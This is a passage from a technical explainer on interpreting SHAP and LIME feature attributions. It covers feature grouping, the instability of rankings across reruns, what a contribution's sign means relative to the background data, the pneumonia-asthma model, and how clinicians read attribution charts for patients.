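The even split assumes that SHAP fills in an unknown tax figure with one that fits the salary. SHAP's general-purpose software usually takes the figure from a background case instead, so it may pair a surgeon's salary with a student's tax bill. The split then depends on which column the model uses. If the trained model happens to use only salary, salary gets the whole 0.12 and tax gets zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) presents this as a trade-off. Filling in values that fit spreads credit over correlated features,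 which can reveal hidden dependencies, while ignoring the correlation describes the model's own formula. A policy researcher who wants to know whether a model uses tax records needs the description of the formula. To find out whether income matters more than credit history, the researcher should group the salary and tax columns, which together get 0.12 either way.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply the Shapley rule to groups of features instead of single features, so that all the members of a group become known together. They suggest forming groups either by meaning (everything about the car, everything about the driver) or by correlation. They say there is no gold standard for grouping, and that it may be worth trying several groupings.

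A quicker method is to add up the contributions on an existing chart. Jullum and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as treating each group as a single feature if the groups are independent and the model adds their effects together. Otherwise the answers can differ. Suppose features A, B and C together raise a prediction by 0.30, but only when all three are known. Each gets 0.10, so A and B sum to 0.20. If A and B are treated as a single feature, that group and C get 0.15 each. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that the two methods differed more in a linear model as the features became more correlated. In a nonlinear model with interactions between groups, they differed widely even when the features were independent.

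In the A, B and C example, merging two other features alone raises C's contribution from 0.10 to 0.15. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) points out that this is odd, since C's influence on the outcome has not changed. The contribution is a share of a total, so it depends on how many features the total is divided among.

Grouping features can also hide individual contributions that a reviewer needs to see. Jullum and colleagues apply their method to a car insurance model with three groups: personal information (13 features), track record (4) and the car (4). For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted chance of a claim the most. They find this unsurprising, given her 27-mile drive to work and her two children who drive. But the group also contains gender, marital status and single parenthood, and a reviewer checking for discrimination can't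 tell from the group's total which of these the model used. Personal information also had more chances to reach a large total because it contains more features. Analysts should choose the groups before they see the chart, because a suitable choice can put almost anything on top.

### Why the order can change on a rerun

Two runs of LIME or Kernel SHAP on the same patient and the same model can produce different rankings, because both methods use random samples. LIME draws new artificial cases each time it runs. Kernel SHAP samples the possible groups of features when there are too many to try them all, and analysts often draw a fresh sample of background data as well. One exception is Tree SHAP, a version for tree-based models, which doesn't sample groups and gives the same answer every time if the background data stay the same.

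Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using 1,000 artificial cases per run and asking for the top five features. Only three features appeared every time, and their order varied. In a separate set of 20 runs, pairs of runs had the same top feature 61% of the time. For two patients in the sepsis data, the rates were 37% and 31%. A typical LIME chart is probably more stable than this, because 1,000 artificial cases is a fifth of the LIME software's default and very few for a model with 600 inputs.

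Analysts also cannot assume that default settings are adequate. Captum, a popular explanation library, defaults to 25 samples for Kernel SHAP and 50 for LIME. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found that these were too few for many of their neural networks, and that the number needed varied between networks, even on the same data.

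SHAP's rankings can change too. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, with a new sample of 100 background cases each time. In their example of a refused loan applicant, the top three features in the first explanation were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

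That example is extreme. With the same type of neural network, the most common top feature ranked first in 96–97% of explanations on a small German credit dataset and a diabetes dataset. On a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most common top feature ranked first in only 70% of explanations, and two runs disagreed about the top feature 43% of the time. This model had ten features, and the software could try all 1,024 combinations of them, so the changes in ranking probably came mostly from the background samples. Rankings could also change for high-confidence predictions.

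Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that rankings changed much less between runs. On census data with 12 features, two Kernel SHAP runs ranked the features almost identically (a median correlation of 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement), and LIME was nearly as consistent at 0.944. Patel used large samples, with 1,500 groups for Kernel SHAP and 5,000 artificial cases for LIME. The Kernel SHAP reruns also changed only which groups the program tried, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new background cases. Whether rankings change enough between runs to matter therefore depends on the setting, and an analyst has to rerun the explanation to find out.

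Some variants try to settle the order before they report it. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds a test to the step in which LIME picks its features one by one. LIME picks whichever feature is most correlated with the part of the predictions that the linear model hasn't yet explained. S-LIME compares the best candidate with the runner-up and accepts it only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

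Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two candidates' correlations, *s*² is the variance of the difference between them, *n* is the number of artificial cases and *Z*_α is a cut-off from the normal distribution (1.645 for a 5% error rate). The formula includes the 2 because a second run would have its own sampling error. If the gap is too small, the program estimates how many artificial cases it needs and starts again. If the gap is half the required width, it needs four times as many cases. On the breast cancer case, S-LIME gave the same top four features in all 20 runs. On the sepsis cases, its runs always agreed on the leading feature, though Zhou and colleagues allowed it up to 100,000 artificial cases.

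Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, offer tests for existing rankings. They explained 30 cases from each of five datasets, 50 times per case. On German credit data, with a 5% error rate, their test typically confirmed only which feature ranked first, and for more than a quarter of the applicants it couldn't confirm even that. This result is compatible with the 96–97% that Hwang and colleagues report for similar data, because the neural networks differ and a feature can fail a strict test but still rank first on most reruns.

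The paper's results are more encouraging for readers who only want to know which features belong at the top. SPRT-SHAP, one of the paper's two sampling methods, verified the set of top five features in all ten combinations of dataset and error rate, but failed to verify their order in nine of them.

The other method, StableSHAP, saves effort by resampling only the features whose places are in doubt. The number of draws it needs for each of two features is roughly

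$$n'=\left(\frac{Z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\left(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2\right)$$

where φ̂ is a feature's estimated contribution, in absolute size if the ranking uses absolute size, and σ is the spread of its individual draws. In the heart patient's chart from Padmanabhan and colleagues, chest pain type contributes −0.15 and ST slope +0.14. If the spread were 0.2 for both, confirming which is larger would take about 3,100 draws per feature at a 5% error rate. Separating 0.15 from 0.05 would take about 31.

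Chest pain type and ST slope are best read as tied for first place. Enough sampling would separate them, but a difference of one percentage point would rarely matter to a doctor, and a different background sample could reverse it. S-LIME caps the number of artificial cases because no amount of sampling can separate two features with equal effects.

A stable ranking can also be misleading. Some analysts use K-means clustering to condense the background data into a few typical cases, and Hwang and colleagues found that this makes reruns agree much better. They then compared the results with explanations that used the full training data as background. On the large credit dataset, with a decision tree as the model, the top three features differed by more than the study's benchmark in 89% of comparisons for K-means, against 6% for ordinary random samples. Condensing the data had changed the baseline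 for the explanations, even though reruns agreed with each other.

### Comparing sizes

A LIME coefficient and a SHAP value may both appear as 0.05 on a chart, but they measure different things. Suppose a linear model raises the probability of approval by 0.004 for each year of age, and applicants have an average age of 40 with a standard deviation of 13 years. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so age contributes zero for a 40-year-old and 0.104 for a 66-year-old. If the analyst has switched off LIME's division of features into ranges, as Patel did, LIME reports the slope per standard deviation, which is 0.052 for both applicants. With the ranges on, LIME would usually report another figure, though all of these figures describe the same model correctly.

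Patel handles the mismatch by converting each contribution into a share of the total absolute size of the contributions in its chart. This removes the units, but the two methods still measure different things. The 40-year-old's age, for example, would have a share of zero under SHAP and a positive share under LIME.

Bar sizes within a single patient's SHAP chart are comparable because the bars share a unit and together add up to the gap between the patient's prediction and the baseline. Comparisons between patients are less reliable. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using SHAP to compare individual patients across subgroups, because the contributions aren't calibrated across different populations. LIME builds a separate linear model for each patient, and some of these models fit poorly. In Patel's main test, the median linear model reproduced about 55% of the variation in predictions,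 and a fifth of the models reproduced less than half.

The size of a feature's contribution also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Patel took a finished model and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equal ranges, so that everyone under about 41 counted as 29. This hardly affected the model's accuracy. Age's SHAP contribution typically changed 59 times as much as it did between reruns, or by about 5% of the chart's total absolute size, yet the top three features usually stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues, however, found that small changes in size reordered the top features. The results probably differ because a smaller change is enough to reorder the leading features when their contributions are closer together.

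### From one case to the whole model

A feature can dominate one person's chart and hardly matter for most other people. Suppose a loan model is applied to 1,000 people, 20 of whom have been bankrupt. Bankruptcy contributes −0.30 for each of those 20 and about +0.006 for everyone else, while salary contributes either +0.05 or −0.05 for each person. Bankruptcy ranks first on the 20 charts, but its mean absolute contribution across all 1,000 people is 0.012, less than a quarter of salary's. A reviewer who saw only one of those 20 charts would think the model relied mostly on bankruptcy. Someone given only the averages might overlook a feature that decides 20 applications.

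Model-wide rankings usually come from averages like these, and may not need many cases to be stable. *φ-Table* (2025) compares SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 cases with a reference ranking from up to 600, and finds them stable even at the smaller sizes. The paper adds that a stable ranking doesn't replace other checks. For deep learning models, *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) finds that model-wide rankings still fluctuate with the background sample, even with 1,000 background cases. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were steadier than the middle, so the fluctuation is less of a concern for people who read only the top features of a long list than for those who compare the tenth with the fifteenth.

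Even a reliable model-wide ranking describes only one model. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on each of three datasets, varying only the networks' random starting values. They compared the networks with nearly the best accuracy and found that their explanations for the same cases usually differed widely. A doctor who wants to learn which measurements predict a disease can't get the answer from one model's ranking, because an equally accurate model may rank them differently.

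### Which conclusions hold up

Suppose an analyst checks the ranking in the invented loan chart from the first section by running Kernel SHAP five times with new background samples and recording the range for each feature.

| Feature | Range over five runs (invented) | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | −0.22 to −0.18 | First |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.13 to −0.09 | Shared second |
| Salary | +0.07 to +0.11 | Shared second |
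| Employment length | −0.05 to −0.03 | Fourth |
| All other features | +0.01 to +0.03 | Not ranked |

The analyst can now report that credit score moved this applicant's prediction more than any other feature, compared with this lender's usual applicants. The attributions for debt-to-income ratio and salary overlap in size, so the report shouldn't rank one above the other. Five runs are too few for a formal guarantee, but they will expose an order that changes easily, and they take little time for a single applicant. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases once, roughly ten seconds per case. Rerunning every explanation in a large portfolio would take days, so a reviewer might rerun only a sample.

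Grouping salary with the debt-to-income ratio needs more thought, because the ratio already includes the applicant's income. In the original chart, the ratio contributes −0.12 and salary +0.09, so their total is −0.03, which would rank the pair below employment length. A reader who saw only that total would conclude that income and debt hardly mattered, when two large contributions had nearly cancelled out. The report should therefore give each feature's contribution alongside the group's total.

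Because the last row is a net figure, the analyst needs the full list of contributions, which the software has already computed, to see how much the omitted features contribute. In the original chart, the absolute contributions of the four named features add up to 0.45. If those of the omitted features add up to 0.05, the four account for 90% of the total, and it's fair to call them the main contributors to this prediction. If the omitted features add up to 0.40, the four account for only slightly more than half, and the report should include that figure next to the ranking.

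## What does the sign of a contribution mean?

Most of the people whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed check the sign of certain features, for example to see whether salary contributes positively to a loan approval. A reader could take a plus sign beside "salary" in three ways:

- This applicant's salary pushed the prediction above the reference (the base value).
- A higher salary would push the prediction higher still.
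- A higher salary would make the applicant more likely to repay.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. An applicant who overstates her salary by 5,000 may raise her predicted chance of approval, but she is no better able to repay. The sign of a SHAP value supports only the comparison with the reference. Hwang and colleagues describe the sign in the usual way, as the direction of a feature's influence on the prediction, but many readers will take "direction" to mean what happens to the prediction when the feature's value increases.

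### One salary, two signs

Suppose a lender's model is a weighted sum in which each thousand of annual salary adds 0.002 to the predicted probability of approval. If SHAP fills in unknown features from the background data, a feature's contribution in such a model is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where *w* is the feature's weight, *x* is this person's value and *x̄* is the background mean. An applicant earns 50 thousand. Against a background with a mean salary of 40 thousand, her salary contributes 0.002 × (50 − 40) = +0.02. Against a background with a mean of 65 thousand, it contributes 0.002 × (50 − 65) = −0.03. The slope is positive in both cases, and a raise to 55 thousand would add 0.01 to her prediction either way.

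Both backgrounds could come from the same lender. The mean salary might be 40 thousand among all applicants and 65 thousand among those who got a loan. Her salary then helps her compared with applicants in general and hurts her compared with successful ones. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) likewise concludes that, in a linear model, a negative contribution from a feature with a positive weight means that the value is lower than in the background. A reviewer who concludes from the minus sign that the model penalises high salaries has misread it.

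The sign of an average SHAP value can also differ from the sign against a particular background case. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that a SHAP value for a background set is the average of the SHAP values against each case in it. If the background consists of three people who earn 20, 30 and 70 thousand, and the applicant's salary contributes +0.06, +0.04 and −0.04 against them, the average is +0.02, even though the salary lowers the prediction relative to the third person.

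### Choosing the background data

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a linear model with a single background case made entirely of zeros, where each feature's contribution is its weight times its value. For the loan model, this background would mean comparing every applicant with someone who earns nothing. Salary would contribute +0.10 for this applicant, but its contribution would be positive for everyone with a salary, so the sign would not distinguish her from other applicants with a salary.

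With a reference of zero, the sign also depends on how the data are coded. Suppose a model lowers the probability of approval by 0.04 for women. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, gender contributes −0.04 for a woman and nothing for a man. If men are coded as 1 instead, the same model gives a woman zero and a man +0.04. A reviewer looking for discrimination could see a penalty in a woman's chart under the first coding and nothing under the second. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* points out that using the mean as the reference avoids this problem for linear models. If half the applicants are women, a woman gets −0.02 and a man +0.02 under either coding. However, the reference person is then half female and half male, which never occurs in the data. This is harmless in a linear model, but other models may respond oddly to such a record, which is a reason to average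 over real cases instead.

The background should be the group that the reader wants to compare the person with. A doctor who wants to know why a patient scores higher than others on the ward needs the ward's patients as the background. A policy researcher who wants to know why an applicant scored lower than those who got loans needs the approved applicants. The reasons a lender must legally give for a refusal are a separate matter. Printing the comparison on the chart, as in "salary: +0.02 compared with all applicants", can prevent much of the confusion.

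The background can be the same person at an earlier date. Suppose an applicant's salary rose from 40 to 50 thousand over a year in which the lender retrained its model and the weight on salary fell from 0.003 to 0.002 per thousand. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* splits salary's contribution to the change in her prediction into two parts. The change in her salary contributes the average weight times the rise, or 0.0025 × 10 = +0.025. The change in the model contributes the change in weight times her average salary, or −0.001 × 45 = −0.045. Salary therefore takes 0.02 off her prediction compared with last year, even though she earns more. Without the split, she might think that the raise had lowered her prediction.

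The sign also depends on how the software fills in unknown features. Suppose people with higher salaries ask for larger loans, with a correlation of 0.8. The model adds 0.02 for each standard deviation of salary and subtracts 0.10 for each standard deviation of loan size. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, the standard method gives salary a contribution of +0.02. If the software instead fills in loan sizes that fit the known salary, and both features follow a normal distribution, salary gets −0.028. This contribution is negative, even though salary has a positive weight and the applicant earns more than average, because a high salary makes a large loan more likely and a larger loan lowers the model's output.

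### What the sign means in LIME

The meaning of a sign in LIME depends on whether the analyst divides features into ranges. If the analyst turns this setting off and uses raw features, LIME fits a slope, and a plus sign means that predictions tend to rise with the feature among the artificial cases. In the linear loan model, salary therefore gets a plus sign for every applicant.

With the default ranges, LIME compares cases in the applicant's range with cases outside it. Suppose the average salaries in the four ranges are 20, 32, 44 and 64 thousand for all applicants, and 35, 52, 68 and 105 thousand for approved ones. The applicant who earns 50 thousand falls in the third range for all applicants and the second range for approved ones.

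| Quantity (invented example) | All applicants (mean 40) | Approved applicants (mean 65) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP contribution of salary | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| LIME, raw salary | Positive | Positive |
| LIME, salary in four ranges | +0.011 | −0.035 |
| Effect on the prediction of a raise from 50 to 55 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The −0.035 comes from subtracting the average of the other three ranges (about 69 thousand) from the average of her own (52 thousand) and multiplying by the weight. Like the sign of a SHAP value, this sign depends on the other applicants she is compared with. Garreau and von Luxburg's result that LIME's contributions are proportional to a linear model's coefficients still holds, but the multiplier depends on the person's range and can be negative. A reader who sees a LIME chart without the setting can't be certain which kind of sign it has. The label is the best clue, since "salary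 between 44 and 60" indicates ranges and "salary" alone suggests a slope.

### Can a contribution show how the model would respond?

In a linear model, a reader who knows the background mean can recover the slope from a contribution. For example, a contribution of +0.02 for a salary 10 thousand above the mean implies a slope of 0.002 per thousand. But most models that people explain with SHAP are not linear. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a pneumonia model in which the risk of death is somewhat higher at body temperatures of 32–36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. Temperature could have a plus sign for both a patient at 34°C and a patient at 41°C, yet warming would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's.

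*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem has no general solution. If an attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is moderately rich, the method's attributions can be no better than random guessing as a guide to the model's behaviour. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference, and linear if the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. SHAP meets both conditions, and neural networks are easily rich enough.

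A positive SHAP contribution doesn't show whether increasing the feature would increase the prediction. Suppose a loan model uses only salary, predicts 0.50 on average and predicts 0.60 for an applicant who earns 50 thousand. The contributions must add up to the difference between her prediction and the average, so salary gets +0.10 regardless of what the model predicts at 49 or 51 thousand. Now take two versions of this model that differ only between 48 and 52 thousand. In that range, predictions rise by 0.01 per thousand in one version and fall by 0.01 per thousand in the other, and both versions predict 0.60 at 50 thousand. If the background salaries in that range are spread symmetrically around 50 thousand, both versions have the same average prediction and give salary the same +0.10. But a small pay raise would help the applicant under the first version and hurt her under the second.

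Suppose a reader has some rule for deciding from the contribution whether a raise would help. Since the contribution is the same in both versions, the rule must give the answer "it would help" with the same probability *p* in both. It is right with probability *p* for the rising version and 1 − *p* for the falling one. Hence

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models in which a raise helps, and specificity is its lowest chance among those in which a raise hurts. A coin toss scores exactly 1.

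The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP's sign misleads half the time on the models that hospitals and banks use. In many of those models, increasing a feature that pushed the prediction up would probably push it up further. If the lender built the model so that a higher salary can never lower the prediction, the falling version is impossible, but the reader then knows the answer without a chart. The example also depends on the band being narrow. A raise from 50 to 150 thousand covers most of the background range, and it is harder to change the model over that much of the range without changing its average.

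The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, because LIME's contributions don't have to add up to the gap. LIME estimates a slope when it uses raw features, but its default neighbourhood is so wide that a bend between 48 and 52 thousand would hardly affect the fit.

The theorem also applies to deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature and to advising people how to get a different outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly, which can do better than many more complex attribution methods. To find out whether a raise would help, the analyst changes the salary to 55 thousand and looks at the new prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise clinical researchers to use partial dependence plots instead of SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and the predicted risk. These plots show the average prediction across patients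 as one feature varies, while individual conditional expectation plots show a separate curve for each patient. On such a plot, the pneumonia model's temperature curve would fall and then rise, which a single sign cannot show.

The analyst also has to decide what else changes when the feature changes. An applicant who earns 50 thousand a year and pays 15 thousand of it on her debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. If she earned 55 thousand, the ratio would drop to about 27%. An analyst who changes the salary and leaves the ratio at 30% is describing someone whose debt payments grew with her pay. *Shapley Flow* (2020) separates a feature's direct impact on the prediction from its indirect impact through other features, using a diagram with arrows that show which features affect which. In tests on linear models with 1,000 cases per dataset, it was the only one of the methods compared that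 recovered both impacts without error. Outside such tests, someone has to draw the diagram, and a wrong arrow will produce wrong impacts.

### The model in which asthma lowered the risk

A sign can correctly describe the model's response relative to the reference and still be dangerous as advice. In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Another team trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

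Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the model was supposed to help decide who needed a hospital bed. Used that way, it could have led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home because of their low death rate, and those patients would have missed the treatment that kept it low.

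The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use with patients. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they could change its weight on asthma from negative to positive, or to zero. They could have repaired the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but they were more worried about patterns they couldn't see, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive care. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite the case as one of a black-box model that learned something wrong, although the researchers found the error through readable rules.

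Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and terms for ten pairs of features, on the log-odds scale. Each curve averages zero over the training patients. Apart from the pair terms, the curve's value for a patient therefore equals the feature's SHAP value computed with those training patients as the background.

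This centring can also make the sign misleading. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and asthma lowers the model's log-odds of death by 0.30. Asthma then contributes −0.27 for a patient who has it and +0.03 for a patient who doesn't. A doctor who sees "asthma +0.03" and overlooks the patient's value may conclude that the model treats asthma as a risk factor, when it actually predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

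### What an unexpected sign is good for

Asthma's negative sign was useful because it contradicted what doctors knew. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that doctors who considered the rule thought it was probably a true pattern. They suggested that it arose not only from the intensive treatment but also because people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. This explanation rests on the judgement of people who knew how the hospital worked, and no attribution method could have supplied it.

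In the newer model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Other oddities came from the way staff recorded the data. The predicted risk was lower for patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, which suggests that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked well. Staff had also apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero, since 91% of patients had that value and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A SHAP chart for one of these patients might show a small minus beside "heart rate = 0", and a reviewer who looked only at the sign would miss that the value was impossible for a living patient.

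But a surprising sign can be correct. Suppose a laboratory machine reads lactate too high when it is warm, and a model receives both the reading and the machine's temperature. A good model will give the temperature a negative weight to correct the reading. The chart then appears to show that a warm machine protects patients, but removing the temperature would make the predictions worse. An expected sign can also hide a fault, because it gives a reviewer no reason to investigate. If asthma had raised the predicted risk by only half as much as it should have, the plus sign would still have looked correct.

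What to do about a bad sign depends on its cause, and proposals for the asthma model differ. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) flattens the asthma curve so that asthmatic patients get an average risk, and calls this conservative because their risk should arguably be higher. Deleting the feature and retraining is less reliable, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the model's 46 features and could take over part of the pattern. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the developers added a missing feature highly correlated with asthma and retrained the model, it would probably show asthma raising the risk. Treatment intensity is an obvious candidate, but the hospital needs the prediction when a patient arrives, before anyone knows how intensive the treatment will be.

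*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) uses the asthma case to argue that feature attribution is not enough. It leaves the pattern in place and proposes showing doctors the assumptions about future treatment behind a risk score, alongside the score itself. A doctor who saw "low risk, assuming intensive care" would have a reason to admit the patient.

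Policy research has the same problem when governments respond to the thing they are trying to change. In *On Understanding the Influence of Controllable Factors with a Feature Attribution Algorithm*, Kovvuri, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest on 70% of 3,936 records from 12 UK regions during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict whether each infected person was passing the virus to more than one other person on average. The model was right 94.4% of the time. The five features SHAP ranked highest included tight restrictions on cafés and pubs, as well as the daily number of infections, which governments cannot set directly.

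Kovvuri and colleagues therefore developed a variant, CAFA, that changes only the controllable features in its artificial cases and gives the others a contribution of zero. They define "controllable" broadly, and in a breast cancer dataset they include the size of the tumour and which breast it is in. For COVID-19, restrictions on cafés and pubs again came first. Kovvuri and colleagues present these as the most effective measures and note that the result fits the World Health Organization's advice about crowded and enclosed places.

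The ranking may well be right, but CAFA measures how the model's prediction depends on the restrictions, not how the epidemic depended on them. Governments often close cafés and pubs in the same week as other venues, and they do so because infections are rising. A model can predict well from such data without separating the effect of one closure from that of another, or from the rise in infections that prompted both. To estimate what closing cafés achieved, a policy researcher would have to compare regions that closed them with similar regions that kept them open.

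## How do clinicians read attributions about a patient?

The fourteen doctors whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed used attributions to study models. A cardiologist who gets an alert about a patient at home has less time and must decide whether to phone her, call her in or do nothing. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 German health professionals (12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist) to read explanations with such decisions in mind. All routinely interpret the blood tests in question, and eight had never used AI at work.

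The explanations came from a prototype that predicts the risk of decompensation, a worsening of heart failure that often puts patients in hospital. In the planned system, a skin patch will measure NT-proBNP (a marker that rises when the heart is under strain), haemoglobin, lactate, potassium, creatinine, pH and sodium in the blood. A risk of up to 33% will call for routine checks and one of 34–66% for closer monitoring. Above 67%, the system will alert the cardiologist, who will review the data and the patient's history and contact the patient if necessary.

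The patch wasn't ready, so Haas and colleagues trained a random forest on 173 sets of laboratory results and showed every participant the same past case. They describe the model as unfit for clinical use, and no hospital had deployed the system.

The invented chart below imitates such an alert. Unlike a standard SHAP chart, it includes last month's results and the usual ranges for an adult woman.

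*Invented chart: a woman with heart failure at home (base value 0.50, prediction 0.78)*

| Feature | Now | Last month | Usual range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP (pg/ml) | 3,600 | 3,500 | Below 125 | +0.18 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dl) | 10.1 | 12.6 | 12–16 | +0.07 |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.1 | +0.05 |
| Sodium (mmol/l) | 139 | 138 | 135–145 | −0.03 |
| Three other features | | | | +0.01 |

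### Comparing the top feature with clinical expectation

A cardiologist will probably look at NT-proBNP first and find it unsurprising. One cardiologist interviewed said it was what they would have guessed at first glance. Ten of the 15 participants said the SHAP explanation agreed with their own clinical reasoning or their assessment of the case.

That agreement is weak evidence that the prediction is right. A model can rank NT-proBNP first for every patient, including those it gets wrong. Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, had also screened the case and its explanations for plausibility before the interviews. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of intensive-care clinicians, that SHAP with XGBoost gave more "clinically sensible" charts than the other combinations they tried. If developers pick the method whose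 charts look most sensible, clinicians who then find the charts sensible are partly confirming the developers' choice.

An unexpected top feature, like an unexpected clinical sign, gives the clinician something to check. If potassium had come first in the invented chart, she might suspect a spoiled blood sample and repeat the test before changing any treatment.

Attributions can also change what clinicians consider important. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) told 39 nurses and physicians that a model had flagged a hospital patient as likely to deteriorate. The participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three types of explanation, one at a time, and could revise their ranking after each. All three influenced the rankings, and attributions had the most significant effect.

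The attributions in that experiment came from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, so the result may not carry over to LIME or SHAP. The patients were synthetic, made by altering real records. The participants' first rankings weren't fully independent of the model, because the table of patient data showed only the 13 of its 55 features that appeared in at least one explanation. A participant who would have picked another feature couldn't see its values.

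### Checking the value, its normal range and its trend

In the invented chart, NT-proBNP is far above the usual range, but it was just as high last month. Haemoglobin has dropped by a fifth. A cardiologist who knows this patient would probably worry more about the haemoglobin, although its bar is less than half as long as NT-proBNP's.

Participants in the heart-failure study asked for this kind of information. A nurse said that normal ranges would make the SHAP chart complete. One cardiologist said that the trend in several of the blood values matters more than a single reading, and gave a steep rise as an example. Another said that an 83% risk meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately or adjust treatment.

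Doctors are used to comparing a result with its range in healthy people, but a SHAP value is relative to the background data. If the background patients have an average NT-proBNP of 4,000, a patient with 1,500 will probably get a negative SHAP value for it. A doctor in a hurry could take that as reassurance, even though 1,500 is many times the usual upper limit.

The base value can be far from what a doctor would call normal. Of the 173 sets of results behind the prototype, 95 came from patients who had decompensated. If all 173 sets also served as the background data, the base value would be a risk of about 55%, which is much too high for a typical patient who is stable at home.

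Printing last month's results beside the chart would help the doctor but wouldn't change the prediction, because the prototype's model receives only one set of results at a time. A patient whose NT-proBNP has been 3,600 for a year therefore gets the same risk and the same bars as one who has gone from 900 to 3,600 in a week, if their other results match. The developers would have to add earlier results as inputs for the model to respond to the rise. Brown and colleagues' model takes measurements over time, and each measurement gets its own attribution score. One example chart highlights the oxygen a patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission.

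Even in published work, researchers can misinterpret attributions by following the bars without checking the values. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained models to classify whether a person's diabetes was in remission, using data from 233 people with diabetes who had had weight-loss surgery. For one patient, they report a predicted probability of remission of 0.240, against a base value of 0.385. The largest contributions were −0.080 for eating one meal a day, −0.039 for four snacks a day, −0.039 for a weight of 67 kg and −0.030 for having regained 24% of the lost weight.

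The paper adds that "persisting hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar) reduced this patient's chances. But it gives the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, as 5.5%. The study's definition of remission requires an HbA1c below 6.5%, so 5.5% counts in the patient's favour. A doctor who compared the value with its range would have noticed the contradiction.

The base value is also odd. Since 63% of the patients were in remission, the average predicted probability of remission should be near 0.63. The reported 0.385 is much closer to the 37% who were not in remission. The chart may show the probability of *non*-remission, in which case every sign means the opposite of what the paper says. A poorly calibrated model or an unusual background sample could also explain the low value.

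Algeffari and colleagues asked five clinicians at one institution to rate the SHAP explanations. On average, the clinicians gave 4.6 for how well the important features matched clinical experience, but only 3.8 for how easily they could interpret the waterfall plot. Two of the five wanted trends, such as HbA1c over several visits, instead of single measurements. An endocrinologist warned that colleagues without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for a clinical effect size. In the invented chart, a clinician who made that mistake would take haemoglobin's +0.07 to mean that restoring the patient's haemoglobin would cut her risk by seven percentage points.

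### Adding what the model does not know

The prototype's model uses seven blood values and has no data on whether the patient is breathless, has gained three kilograms since Monday or has stopped taking her tablets. A cardiologist can find this out in a few minutes by phoning the woman in the invented case, and her answers may change the meaning of the chart. If she has swollen ankles and sleeps upright, extra fluid may be diluting her blood, and the fall in haemoglobin fits a worsening heart. If she feels well but has had black stools, she may be bleeding, and she needs urgent help for a different problem from the one in the alert.

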